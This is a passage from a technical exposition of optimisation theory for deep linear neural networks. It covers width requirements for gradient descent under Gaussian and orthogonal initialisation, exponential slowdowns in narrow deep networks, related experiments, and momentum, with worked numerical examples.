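A Gaussian matrix with m rows multiplies a vector's squared length by m on average. The first L − 1 layers have m rows each and the last has k, so the product of the weights multiplies an input's expected squared length by $m^{L-1}k$. The factor α² cancels this exactly. Without it, a network with 10 layers, 100 units per layer and one output would typically lengthen its inputs by a factor of about a billion. Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme, serves the same purpose by scaling down the random weights themselves.

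The theorem requires the width to be at least a constant C times the formula in the previous section, whose first term is $L\,r\kappa^3k\,(1+\|\Phi\|^2)$, and the step size η to be at most $k/(3L\|X\|^2)$. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, every step t satisfies

$$F(t)-F^* \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{\eta L\,\sigma_r(X)^2}{4k}\Big)^t\,\big(F(0)-F^*\big).$$

At the largest allowed step size, the bracket equals 1 − 1/(12κ), so gradient descent gets within ε of the minimum in at most about 12κ·log((F(0) − F*)/ε) steps, whatever the depth and width. The starting gap F(0) − F* doesn't grow with depth or width either, because it is at most a constant times $\max\{1,\ \log(r/\delta)/k,\ \|\Phi\|^2\}\cdot\|X\|_F^2$. For linear regression, the factor per step from the PL argument was 1 − 1/κ, so the two guarantees differ only in the constant multiplying κ.

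The required width is much less practical. With 10 layers, 10 outputs, r = 100, κ = 10 and ‖Φ‖ = 1, the first term alone is 20 million units per layer, before multiplying by C. The theorem shows how the required width scales, but it is no help in choosing the width of an actual network.

### How one step changes the predictions

The proof follows the network's outputs on the training data. By the reduction to rank r, we can assume that X has r linearly independent columns and that Y = ΦX, so F* = 0. Write $W_{j:i}$ for the partial product $W_j\cdots W_i$, with the convention that an empty product is the identity. The k by r matrix of errors is $E = \alpha W_{L:1}X - Y$, and the gradient for layer i is

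$$G_i = \alpha\,W_{L:i+1}^\top\,E\,(W_{i-1:1}X)^\top .$$

One step of gradient descent replaces the product of the layers by $(W_L-\eta G_L)\cdots(W_1-\eta G_1)$. Now multiply this out. The term with no gradients is the old product. The L terms with exactly one gradient give the first-order change, and the rest contain η² or a higher power. Multiplying by αX on the right and subtracting Y gives

$$E(t+1) = E(t) - \eta\alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_{L:i+1}W_{L:i+1}^\top\,E(t)\,(W_{i-1:1}X)^\top(W_{i-1:1}X) + H(t),$$

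where H(t) collects the higher-order terms and all the weights on the right are those at step t.

Each term of the sum multiplies the error by a k by k matrix on the left and an r by r matrix on the right. To turn this into a single matrix acting on the error, stack the columns of E into one vector of length kr, written vec(E). The Kronecker product M ⊗ N is the block matrix whose block in row a and column b is the number $M_{ab}$ times the matrix N. For symmetric M, it satisfies vec(NEM) = (M ⊗ N)·vec(E). Therefore

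$$\mathrm{vec}\,E(t+1) = \big(I-\eta P(t)\big)\,\mathrm{vec}\,E(t) + \mathrm{vec}\,H(t),$$

$$P(t) = \alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big[(W_{i-1:1}X)^\top(W_{i-1:1}X)\Big]\otimes\Big[W_{L:i+1}W_{L:i+1}^\top\Big].$$

This prediction matrix is the tangent kernel of the network on the reduced data, so a positive lower bound on its eigenvalues again gives the PL inequality along the path.

The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product of two symmetric matrices are the products of their eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue of a sum is at least the sum of the smallest eigenvalues, and the largest is at most the sum of the largest. So

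$$\lambda_{\min}(P)\ \ge\ \alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^L \sigma_{\min}(W_{i-1:1}X)^2\;\sigma_{\min}(W_{L:i+1})^2 ,$$

$$\lambda_{\max}(P)\ \le\ \alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^L \sigma_{\max}(W_{i-1:1}X)^2\;\sigma_{\max}(W_{L:i+1})^2 .$$

Term i contains every layer except layer i. Suppose each partial product stretched all the relevant vectors by exactly √m per layer. The L − 1 layers in each term would then contribute $m^{L-1}$, which α² would reduce to 1/k. P would equal $(L/k)\,X^\top X\otimes I$, which is the limit of P(0) as the width goes to infinity with the depth fixed. A very wide network therefore initially trains like linear regression, but L/k times as fast. All L layers change the predictions in nearly the same way, so the step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/L.

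### One step of a two-layer network

Take two inputs, two examples, one output and four hidden units, so that α = 1/2. Let

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\\1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition number is κ = 4. The network's outputs on the two examples are 2 and −1/2, the errors are 1 and −1, and the loss is 1. With one output, the second factor of each Kronecker product is just a number:

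$$P(0)=\tfrac14\Big(\|W_2\|^2X^\top X+(W_1X)^\top(W_1X)\Big)
=\tfrac14\left[\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}16&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\right]
=\begin{pmatrix}8&0.5\\0.5&1.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are about 8.04 and 1.71. With these tidy weights, even four hidden units come fairly close to the infinite-width limit $2X^\top X$, whose eigenvalues are 8 and 2.

The theorem's limit on the step size is 1/24, or about 0.042. With η = 0.04, the first-order rule predicts new errors of

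$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}-0.04\begin{pmatrix}7.5\\-1.25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.70\\-0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

Updating both weight matrices and recomputing the outputs gives 0.704 and −0.951. These differ from the first-order prediction by 0.004 and −0.001, which is the higher-order term H(0), equal to $\alpha\eta^2G_2G_1X$ in a two-layer network. The loss falls from 1 to 0.70, with most of the improvement on the first example. The second error shrinks by only 5%. It lies along the direction with the smaller eigenvalue, which determines the long-run convergence rate.

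### Products of Gaussian matrices at the start

For the eigenvalue bounds to be useful, the partial products must start out close to multiples of an isometry, i.e. they must stretch all the relevant vectors by about the same factor. A single fixed vector v is the easy case. Multiply it by q independent Gaussian matrices with m rows each. The ratio

$$\frac{\|A_q\cdots A_1v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

is a product of q independent random variables, each of which is a sum of m squared standard Gaussians. Divided by m, each variable has mean 1 and variance 2/m. Its logarithm also has variance of about 2/m when m is large, and the q logarithms add up to a variance of about 2q/m.

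This is why deeper networks need to be wider. After 100 matrices of width 100, the logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so two input directions can easily differ in length by a factor of two or more. At width 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.07. Hanin and Nica (2018) proved in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* that the logarithm of the length becomes Gaussian when the number of matrices and their size go to infinity together.

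Du and Hu use a bound for finite widths. If m is at least a constant times q, the length is within 10% of $m^{q/2}\|v\|$, except with probability at most $e^{-cm/q}$ for some constant c > 0. They prove this by bounding the moments of the q independent variables. A product can have as many as L matrices, so the bound on the probability can be as large as $e^{-cm/L}$.

The next step extends the single-vector bound to all vectors at once. The transpose of $W_{L:i}$ acts on vectors with k entries, and some set of at most $300^k$ unit vectors contains one within distance 0.01 of every such unit vector. A union bound over this set works if $300^k e^{-cm/L}$ is small, so the width must be at least a constant times Lk. For $W_{i:1}X$, the vectors have r entries, and Du and Hu use a finer set, with spacing 0.01/√κ, which requires a width of order L·r·log κ. Up to the appropriate power of √m, all singular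 values of $W_{L:i}$ then lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and those of $W_{i:1}X$ lie between $0.8\,\sigma_r(X)$ and $1.2\,\|X\|$.

Products of middle layers alone, such as $W_3W_2$ in a network with four layers, are harder to bound. They act on vectors with $m$ entries, and a finite set covering those vectors would have exponentially many members in $m$, far too many when the bound for each member can fail with probability $e^{-cm/L}$. Du and Hu instead split the $m$ coordinates into about $L$ blocks, bound each block separately and add the results. This adds a factor of $\sqrt L$, so they show that a middle product of $q$ layers has norm at most a constant times $\sqrt L\,m^{q/2}$.

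The √L at least partly reflects how the norm of a product of Gaussian matrices grows with the number of matrices. For a fixed number q of square Gaussian matrices, the largest squared singular value of the product approaches $m^q$ times $(q+1)^{q+1}/q^q$ as m goes to infinity. The second factor is roughly e·q for large q, so the norm grows like √q relative to $m^{q/2}$. With 10 matrices, the norm is about 5.3 times $m^{5}$. The smallest singular value of a square Gaussian matrix is close to zero, but this isn't a problem here because the terms of P(t) contain only partial products that begin at the data or end at the output.

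### Why the good conditioning lasts

Every step changes all the layers, so a well-conditioned start is not enough. Du and Hu prove three statements together by induction on $t$. Let $F_0$ be the theorem's upper bound on the starting loss.

1. The loss has decayed at the promised rate: $F(t)\le(1-\eta L\sigma_r(X)^2/4k)^tF_0$.
2. The partial products are still well conditioned, with 0.75 and 1.25 in place of the initial 0.8 and 1.2, and the middle products still have norm at most a constant times $\sqrt L\,m^{q/2}$.
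3. No layer has moved further than a fixed distance R from its start:

$$\|W_i(t)-W_i(0)\|_F\ \le\ R=\frac{24\,\sqrt{F_0k}\,\|X\|}{L\,\sigma_r(X)^2}.$$

All three hold at t = 0. Suppose the first two hold up to step t. The gradient of layer i contains the scaling factor, the error, and the partial products on either side of the layer. The scaling factor cancels the $m^{(L-1)/2}$ from the partial products, so the gradient has Frobenius norm at most $3\|X\|\sqrt{F/k}$, which does not depend on the width. The loss decays geometrically, so the gradients do too, and the total distance travelled is at most the sum of a geometric series. This sum gives R, and the step size cancels in it because proportionally more steps are needed to reduce the loss when each step is smaller.

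The second part of the argument uses the network's width. The entries of $W_i(0)$ have typical size 1, so the matrix has spectral norm of order √m, while R doesn't grow with m. In a wide enough network, each layer therefore changes by a tiny fraction of its starting size, and the network stays in the lazy regime, where it behaves much like its linearisation at the starting weights.

But there are L such changes, and they could compound. Write $\Delta_i = W_i(t)-W_i(0)$ and expand

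$$W_{j:i}(t) = \big(W_j(0)+\Delta_j\big)\cdots\big(W_i(0)+\Delta_i\big).$$

A term with s of the changes has at most $L^s$ possible arrangements. Each change replaces a layer of size √m by one of size at most R. It also cuts the remaining product into one more piece, and each piece made of middle layers can cost a factor of order √L. So every additional change multiplies the bound by about

$$L\cdot\sqrt L\cdot\frac{R}{\sqrt m}=\frac{L^{3/2}R}{\sqrt m}.$$

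If m is a large enough multiple of $L^3R^2$, this ratio is small, so the terms shrink rapidly and the partial products stay close to their starting values. Products that include the data need a further factor of κ, as explained below.

Finally, good conditioning at step t makes the loss decay once more. Using the constants 0.75 and 1.25, the eigenvalue bounds become

$$\frac{3}{10}\cdot\frac{L\,\sigma_r(X)^2}{k}\ \le\ \lambda_{\min}(P(t)),\qquad \lambda_{\max}(P(t))\ \le\ \frac{3L\,\|X\|^2}{k}.$$

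The step size is therefore at most $1/\lambda_{\max}(P(t))$, and the first-order part of the update multiplies the norm of the error by at most $1-\eta\lambda_{\min}(P(t))$. Du and Hu show that the higher-order terms add back at most a sixth of that reduction, again because each step changes a layer by little compared with √m. What remains is a factor of

$$1-\tfrac56\,\eta\,\lambda_{\min}(P(t))\ \le\ 1-\frac{\eta L\,\sigma_r(X)^2}{4k},$$

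which closes the induction. This factor applies to the norm of the error. The loss is half the squared norm and so shrinks at least as fast.

The argument is not circular, because the bound on the movement up to step t + 1 depends only on the losses and the conditioning at earlier steps, and the conditioning at step t + 1 follows from that bound alone.

In the two-layer example, taking the actual starting loss of 1 for $F_0$ gives R = 24. The starting matrix $W_1$ has a Frobenius norm of 2.6, so the bound allows it to move many times its own size. The argument therefore fails at width 4. Even with a constant of 1, the condition $m\ge L^3R^2\kappa$ would require 18,432 hidden units.

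### Where the factors in the width come from

Substituting R into the condition on m shows what each part of the proof costs:

$$L^3R^2\kappa \;=\; L^3\cdot\frac{576\,F_0\,k\,\|X\|^2}{L^2\,\sigma_r(X)^4}\cdot\kappa .$$

The powers of L nearly cancel. Each layer travels a distance proportional to 1/L, because L layers share the work and training needs the same total change in the predictions. That offsets the L² from the number of ways to choose which layers have changed. One factor of L remains, from the √L in the norm of the middle products. The concentration argument separately needs m to be at least of order L, so a better bound on the middle products alone would not remove the dependence on depth. (For Gaussian weights, a width nearly linear in the depth turns out to be necessary.)

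Two of the three powers of κ come from the distance R. The starting loss $F_0$ is at most of order $(1+\|\Phi\|^2)\|X\|_F^2$, ignoring the logarithm, and $\|X\|_F^2\le r\|X\|^2$. Hence

$$\frac{F_0\,\|X\|^2}{\sigma_r(X)^4}\ \lesssim\ r\,(1+\|\Phi\|^2)\,\frac{\|X\|^4}{\sigma_r(X)^4}=r\kappa^2(1+\|\Phi\|^2).$$

The large singular values of X make the gradients large, while the smallest one slows training, so the weights can drift for longer.

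The third factor of κ comes from how Du and Hu control $W_{i:1}X$. They bound the change in this matrix by a multiple of ‖X‖, but they need the change to be small compared with $\sigma_r(X)$. The ratio ‖X‖/$\sigma_r(X)$ is √κ, and the required width grows with the square of this ratio.

### Removing a factor of κ

In *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) use the same induction for random orthogonal starting weights. The width they require has a factor of only κ² and no factor of L. They bound the change in $W_{i:1}$ before bringing in the data, so that step doesn't compare ‖X‖ with $\sigma_r(X)$.

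The same change improves the result for Gaussian weights. Recall that the reduced data have the form X = PS, where P (here not the prediction matrix) has orthonormal columns and S is diagonal. Then $W_{i:1}X=(W_{i:1}P)S$. Since S stays fixed during training, it is enough to keep $W_{i:1}P$ well conditioned. The matrix $W_1(0)P$ is an m by r matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries, so the concentration argument applies to it directly, without the finer spacing of 0.01/√κ. All singular values of $W_{i:1}(0)P$ are close to $m^{i/2}$, and a change of 5% of that size is harmless whatever κ is. The condition on the width becomes a constant times $L^3R^2$, which for Du and Hu's theorem means

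$$L\cdot\max\big\{\,r\kappa^2k\,(1+\|\Phi\|^2),\;\; r\kappa^2\log(r/\delta),\;\; \log L\,\big\}.$$

The other steps of the proof need no more than this. In the earlier example with 20 million units, the first term falls to 2 million. Zou and colleagues say their width condition for linear residual networks is better than Du and Hu's by a factor of order κL. By this analysis, the κ comes from the method of proof, and only the L could reflect a real difference between the architectures.

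Hu and colleagues also replace the rank in their condition with the stable rank $\|X\|_F^2/\|X\|^2$, which is never larger. If X has one singular value equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1, its rank is 100 but its stable rank is about 2. Du and Hu's proof bounds $\|X\|_F^2$ by $r\|X\|^2$, which replaces the stable rank with the rank. One can skip that step for Gaussian weights too, but the concentration argument still needs a width of order Lr.

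### Other algorithms

*A Convergence Analysis of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method in Training Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Liu, Tao and Pan, 2022) extends the framework to momentum, where each step also uses the direction of the previous ones, and keeps Du and Hu's network and Gaussian weights. The number of steps falls from order κ·log(1/ε) to order √κ·log(1/ε), up to a logarithm of κ, but the sufficient width rises to order $Lr\kappa^5k(1+\|\Phi\|^2)$. This increase seems to arise because the bound on how far the weights move is √κ times larger, and because momentum tolerates perturbations of the update only if they are of relative size 1/√κ. At κ = 100, the number of steps falls tenfold, but the width condition is 10,000 times larger than Du and Hu's. Some of this increase may be removable, as with the third κ above.

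*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) uses similar concentration bounds to study gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. The width again has to be at least of order L·log L times a dimension d.

### Two layers need far less width

With only two layers, much narrower networks suffice. Xu, Min and colleagues show in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent For Overparametrized Linear Models* (2025) that if m ≥ d + k and the starting entries are drawn independently from any continuous distribution, gradient descent with suitably small steps converges at a linear rate with probability 1. The required width does not depend on κ or include an unspecified constant.

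The proof allows the weights to move far from their starting values. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitesimal steps, leaves the matrix $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ unchanged, and gradient descent with small steps changes it little. In the two-layer example, the hidden direction v = (1, −1, 0, 0) starts orthogonal to both columns of $W_1$, while $W_2v=2$. The quantity $(W_2v)^2-\|W_1^\top v\|^2$ therefore starts at 4 and stays there under gradient flow, so $\|W_2\|^2$ stays at or above 2. This keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the first term of P(t) at 1/2 or more, and the loss decays at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. The guarantee holds at width 4, whereas Du and Hu's argument would require tens of thousands of units. In general, when m ≥ d + k, at least k linearly independent hidden directions start orthogonal to the columns of $W_1$, which is enough to keep all k singular values of $W_2$ away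 from zero.

Xu and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex in the product of the weights, which for the squared loss means that $XX^\top$ must be invertible. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) assumes only the PL inequality, so its result also covers redundant features. It divides the output by the width instead of its square root. When both layers start with Gaussian weights, a width of a constant times d + k + log(1/δ) is sufficient. If one layer starts at zero and the other is random, the smaller of d and k can replace d + k. Any network that can represent every linear map needs at least min(d, k) hidden units, so this width is optimal up to the constant and the logarithm.

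These results give less control over the running time. At m = d + k, Xu and colleagues prove that the constant in the rate is positive but give no lower bound on it, so convergence could be extremely slow. The largest step size allowed by Zhang and Peyré's theorem contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in the square root of the initial loss gap. Du and Hu's theorem requires far more units, but it guarantees convergence in about κ·log(1/ε) steps at a step size computable from the data, and it holds at any depth.

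## How depth and the starting weights set the required width

The width in Du and Hu's theorem is proportional to the depth L. Unlike one of the theorem's powers of κ, this factor of L does not come from the method of proof. Gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights takes exponentially long on networks that are much deeper than they are wide. If the starting weights are orthogonal instead, the width need not grow with depth.

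### Networks one unit wide

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied the extreme case in which every layer is a single number. The loss is then a function of one product,

$$F(w_1,\dots,w_L)=f(w_1w_2\cdots w_L).$$

The first theorem requires f to be differentiable and, on every interval that runs from −1/2 to a finite point, strictly increasing with bounded slope. The lowest value of f must also lie a fixed amount below everything it reaches to the right of −1/2. The squared loss for a single input 1 with label −1, $f(p)=\tfrac12(p+1)^2$, meets these conditions. (The choice of sign is arbitrary, and a mirror-image result holds for the label 1.)

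The starting weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, which is Xavier initialisation at width one. The probability that a weight lies within distance *a* of zero must be at most a constant times *a*, and the average absolute value of a weight must be less than 1. This absolute value averages about 0.80 for a standard Gaussian and 0.87 for a uniform distribution.

Under these conditions, gradient descent with any step size up to $e^{cL}$ needs at least $e^{cL}$ steps to bring the loss within some fixed distance of its minimum. The probability of an exception is at most $e^{-cL}$. (Here and below, c stands for positive constants that don't depend on L and may differ from place to place.)

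The reason lies in the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_j}=f'(w_1\cdots w_L)\prod_{i\ne j}w_i .$$

For Gaussian weights with variance 1, the product of the other L − 1 weights has an average absolute value of about $0.8^{L-1}$. At L = 100 this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the typical value is even smaller, around 5 × 10⁻²⁸. The average *square* of the product is exactly 1, because extremely rare initializations with enormous products raise the average. This variance therefore preserves the signal on average but not in a typical run.

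Even if the gradient is tiny at the start, training could still be fast if the gradient grew after a few steps. Most of Shamir's proof is devoted to ruling this out. With high probability, every product of L − 1 weights is at most $e^{-2cL}$ and no single weight is smaller than $e^{-cL}$. Doubling one of these products then requires moving the weights by at least about $e^{-cL}/\sqrt L$. Each step with step size $\eta$ moves them by at most about $\eta\sqrt L\,e^{-2cL}$. Even with $\eta = e^{cL/2}$, leaving the flat region takes on the order of $e^{cL/2}/L$ steps.

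Starting every weight near 1 keeps the initial product from vanishing, but training is still slow when the label is negative. Shamir's second theorem assumes that every weight starts within $L^{-c}$ of 1, that the initial product lies between two positive constants, and that the step size is at most a constant. Gradient descent again takes time exponential in L to fit the label −1, because the product has to cross zero and all the weights fall towards zero together. When each of 100 weights has fallen to 3/4, their product is 3 × 10⁻¹³ and the gradients are about as small, but at least one weight still has to change sign.

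Gradient descent does eventually converge. For the squared loss, with small steps and typical starting weights, Shamir proves an upper bound on the number of iterations that is also exponential in L, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### Why Gaussian layers need a width nearly proportional to depth

Hu and colleagues extended this lower bound from width one to any width that grows more slowly than the depth. They assume that the input dimension, the output dimension and all hidden widths are at most a constant times $L^{1-\gamma}$, for some $0 < \gamma \le 1$. They also assume that some linear map fits the labels exactly and that $\|X\|_F$ and $\|Y\|_F$ are of constant size. The starting weights are independent Gaussians whose variance can differ between layers.

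Two further conditions exclude unreasonable scalings. On average, the network may lengthen inputs by at most a power of L, and no layer may shrink them by more than a power of L. Du and Hu's scaling satisfies both conditions.

The theorem then says that for large L and any step size up to $e^{cL^\gamma}$, with probability at least 0.9,

$$0.4\,\|Y\|_F^2 \;<\; F(t) \;<\; 0.6\,\|Y\|_F^2\qquad\text{for the first } e^{cL^\gamma}\text{ steps.}$$

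A network that outputs zero on every example has a loss of $0.5\,\|Y\|_F^2$, so during this time gradient descent does hardly better than predicting zero. The delay is exponential in L when the width is fixed (γ = 1), as in Shamir's theorem, and exponential in √L when the width is √L.

To see the mechanism, recall that a Gaussian layer with m units and entries of variance 1/m multiplies the squared length of a vector by a random factor Z with mean 1 and variance 2/m. What matters after many layers is the average of its logarithm. Since ln(1 + u) is about u − u²/2 for small u,

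$$\mathbb E\,\ln Z\;\approx\;-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac2m\;=\;-\tfrac1m .$$

The L independent layers each multiply the squared length by a random factor. The logarithms of these factors add, so the typical squared length falls like $e^{-L/m}$. At depth L = 100, this is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, for width m = 10, and $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.9, for m = 1,000. The mean squared length is 1 in both cases, but at width 10 only about one random start in a hundred preserves or increases the length.

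The theorem doesn't cover a network whose output is multiplied by a large constant to fix this, because the average output would grow exponentially with depth. Rescaling also wouldn't change how unequally a deep product of narrow Gaussian layers stretches different directions. After 100 layers of width 10, the largest singular value is typically about 350 times the second largest, so the network responds almost exclusively to a single direction of its input.

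Hu and colleagues' proof has the same structure as Shamir's but uses matrix norms instead of absolute values. They bound the average of √Z by 1 − 0.1/m. Across L/10 layers, these factors multiply to at most $e^{-cL^\gamma}$, so any fixed vector almost certainly shrinks by that much. A union bound over finite sets of vectors supported on small blocks of coordinates extends this to the spectral norm of every partial product of at least L/10 layers. Every layer has such a product above or below it, and its gradient contains that product as a factor, so all gradients are exponentially small.

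For some constant a > 0, the bounds on the partial products hold as long as no layer moves by more than a fraction $e^{-0.6aL^\gamma}$ of its size. Within that region, gradients are at most about $e^{-0.9aL^\gamma}$, and the step size is at most $e^{0.2aL^\gamma}$. Gradient descent therefore takes about $e^{0.1aL^\gamma}$ steps to leave the region, up to powers of L.

This lower bound and Du and Hu's upper bound together almost settle how the width must scale with depth for Gaussian weights. A width of order L·log L suffices when the data and the outputs stay fixed, and a width of order $L^{0.99}$ is too small. The lower bound does not show that the other factors in Du and Hu's formula, such as the powers of κ, are necessary. Because its constants are unspecified, it also cannot be used to predict whether a particular network, such as one with 100 layers of 50 units, will train.

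### Orthogonal starting weights

A square matrix is orthogonal if it preserves the length of every vector. Hu and colleagues draw the starting matrices at random from scaled versions of such matrices, so that

$$W_1^\top W_1=mI_d,\qquad W_i^\top W_i=W_iW_i^\top=mI_m\ \ (1<i<L),\qquad W_LW_L^\top=mI_k .$$

This requires m to be at least as large as d and k. The scaling factor α in front of the product is the same as Du and Hu's.

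Orthogonal layers make one step of the Gaussian proof exact, the control of partial products at the start of training. A product of q Gaussian layers stretches the relevant vectors by between 0.8 and 1.2 times $m^{q/2}$, and this holds only if the width is large compared with the depth. For orthogonal layers, every singular value of a partial product is exactly $m^{q/2}$, for any depth and with certainty. The full product $W_L\cdots W_1$ is the exception, because it passes from d inputs through m units to k outputs and can lose part of the signal at the end.

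Every term of the prediction matrix P(0) now equals the same matrix, and

$$P(0)=\frac Lk\,X^\top X\otimes I .$$

Gaussian networks only approach this in the limit of infinite width. Recall the two-layer example with four hidden units, where the eigenvalues of P(0) were about 8.04 and 1.71 instead of 8 and 2. Two hidden units with the orthogonal weights

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

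give exactly 8 and 2 for the same inputs.

Hu and colleagues then run the same induction as Du and Hu. Let R again be the bound on how far any layer moves during training. Because the norms of the partial products are exact, the change in a product of at most L layers, relative to its original size, is at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{R}{\sqrt m}\Big)^L-1 .$$

This stays below 0.1 if m is at least about 110·(LR)². In the Gaussian case the corresponding condition was $m\ge CL^3R^2$, where the third power of L came from the looser bound on products of middle layers. Each layer still travels a distance proportional to 1/L, so now the depth cancels completely:

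$$(LR)^2=\frac{64\,F_0\,k\,\|X\|^2}{\sigma_r(X)^4},$$

where $F_0$ is an upper bound on the starting loss, of order $(1+\log(r/\delta)/k+\|\Phi\|^2)\,\|X\|_F^2$. The failure probability δ enters only here, because the length of the initial output is the one thing the proof leaves to chance.

In terms of the stable rank $\tilde r=\|X\|_F^2/\|X\|^2$, the theorem's condition on the width is

$$m\ \ge\ C\,\tilde r\kappa^2\big(k(1+\|\Phi\|^2)+\log(r/\delta)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad m\ge d .$$

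In the earlier example with a rank of 100, a stable rank of about 2 and κ = 100, the factor $\tilde r\kappa^2$ is about 20,000, whereas $r\kappa^2$ is a million.

With a step size $\eta$ of at most $k/(2L\|X\|^2)$, each step multiplies the gap to the minimum by at most $1-\eta L\sigma_r(X)^2/(2k)$, which is $1-1/(4\kappa)$ at the largest allowed step size. Depth therefore affects the step size but not the required width or the number of steps. Residual layers instead remove the dependence on depth by starting each layer at the identity.

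Width is still needed when the starting weights are orthogonal. As Shamir points out, an orthogonal start at width one sets every weight to 1 or −1. For half of these starts, the product of the weights has the opposite sign to the label, and gradient descent with small steps converges to the saddle at zero, as in the earlier example with three weights of −1. Hu and colleagues' theorem excludes this case only because its constant C requires more than one unit.

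### Experiments on depth and width

Hu and colleagues trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700, testing both Gaussian and orthogonal starting weights at each size. All runs used the same synthetic data set of 16 examples, with 1,024 features and 10 outputs. The inputs and the linear map that generated the labels had standard Gaussian entries. The researchers recorded the loss relative to its initial value after 1,258 and 10,000 steps.

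For both kinds of starting weights, a sharp boundary separated networks that trained from networks that didn't. The width needed for training grew in proportion to depth with Gaussian weights, but stayed roughly the same at all depths with orthogonal weights.

The results match the theory more closely than the theorems guarantee. For data like these, the first term in the orthogonal width condition is more than 10,000 even before multiplying by C, and the second condition requires at least 1,024 units. Every network in the grid was narrower than that. The experiment supports the predicted effect of depth but suggests that the other factors in the formula are far larger than necessary. It used only one well-conditioned data set, so it doesn't test the dependence on κ.

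In Shamir's experiments, depth slowed training in a different way. The networks had 25 by 25 layers, depths L from 2 to 8 and the target −I, with 50 runs for each depth and starting scheme. A run ended when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. With Gaussian starting weights of variance 1/25, the number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth. The same happened when each layer started at the identity plus noise of variance 1/(25L)², but not when the noise had the larger variance 1/(25L).

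These networks were at least three times as wide as they were deep, so $e^{-L/m}$ was never below 0.7. Shrinking lengths therefore can't explain the slow Gaussian runs. A more likely cause is that the input and output were as wide as the hidden layers. Training then depends on every singular value of a square Gaussian product, including the smallest. At this size, each additional layer eventually multiplies the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value by about 9. Du and Hu's condition excludes such networks because it requires m to be much larger than both r and k.

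Shamir reports that exponential slowdowns were not particularly common with other loss functions. The suggested explanation is that a product of matrices can usually go around a flat region, while a product of numbers must pass through zero to change sign.

### Momentum

Neither kind of starting weights changes the number of steps, which remains proportional to κ. Momentum can reduce it to order √κ. In Polyak's version, the heavy-ball method, each update adds a fraction β of the previous one:

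$$W_i(t+1)=W_i(t)-\eta\nabla_{W_i}F(t)+\beta\big(W_i(t)-W_i(t-1)\big).$$

The gain is easiest to see for linear regression. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, the error obeys

$$e_{t+1}=(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,e_t-\beta\,e_{t-1}.$$

Substituting $e_t=z^t$ gives the quadratic equation $z^2-(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)z+\beta=0$. If √β lies between $1-\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ and 1, and ηλ is at most 1, the two roots are complex conjugates. Their product is β, so each has absolute value √β. The error then oscillates and shrinks by a factor of √β per step on average, for every λ that meets these conditions.

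If η is one over the largest curvature, the smallest value of ηλ is 1/κ, and $\sqrt\beta=1-1/(2\sqrt\kappa)$ satisfies the condition in every direction. With the same step size, plain gradient descent reduces the slowest-decaying error by a factor of only 1 − 1/κ per step.

Wang, Lin and Abernethy (2020), in *A Modular Analysis of Provable Acceleration via Polyak's Momentum*, carry this over to deep networks using the lazy regime. There, the errors of a wide network follow the regression recursion, with the eigenvalues of P(0) as curvatures, plus a perturbation that shrinks as the width grows. The PL inequality is not enough because, as they note, the existing heavy-ball result under it gives no better rate than plain gradient descent.

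For orthogonal starting weights, step size $k/(L\|X\|^2)$ and the β above, they prove that the norm of the last two error vectors together is at most

$$8\sqrt\kappa\,\Big(1-\frac{1}{4\sqrt\kappa}\Big)^t$$

times its initial value. At κ = 100, reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most about 460 steps by this bound, compared with about 5,500 by Hu and colleagues' bound for plain gradient descent.

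This requires a width of order $\tilde r\kappa^5\big(k(1+\|\Phi\|^2)+\log(r/\delta)\big)$, still with no factor of L. Wang and colleagues print $\kappa^5/\|X\|^2$ in place of $\tilde r\kappa^5$, apparently because they quote the bound on the starting loss without its factor $\|X\|_F^2$. The printed condition can't be right in general, because it depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying all inputs and labels by 10 would make the required width 100 times smaller, although the training run would be the same once the step size is adjusted.

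The required width is κ³ times larger than for plain gradient descent, or a million times larger at κ = 100. As in the Gaussian result for momentum, one power of κ arises because the bound on how far the weights move is √κ times larger.

The other two powers of κ arise because, with momentum, the proof can't analyse each step on its own. For plain gradient descent, the eigenvalues of P(t) only need to stay within a constant factor of their ideal range. With momentum, the proof compares the whole run with a recursion based on P(0), so P(t) may differ from P(0) by at most a fraction of the smallest eigenvalue of P(0). This tolerance is of order 1/κ relative to the largest eigenvalue, and the required width grows as the inverse square of the relative tolerance.

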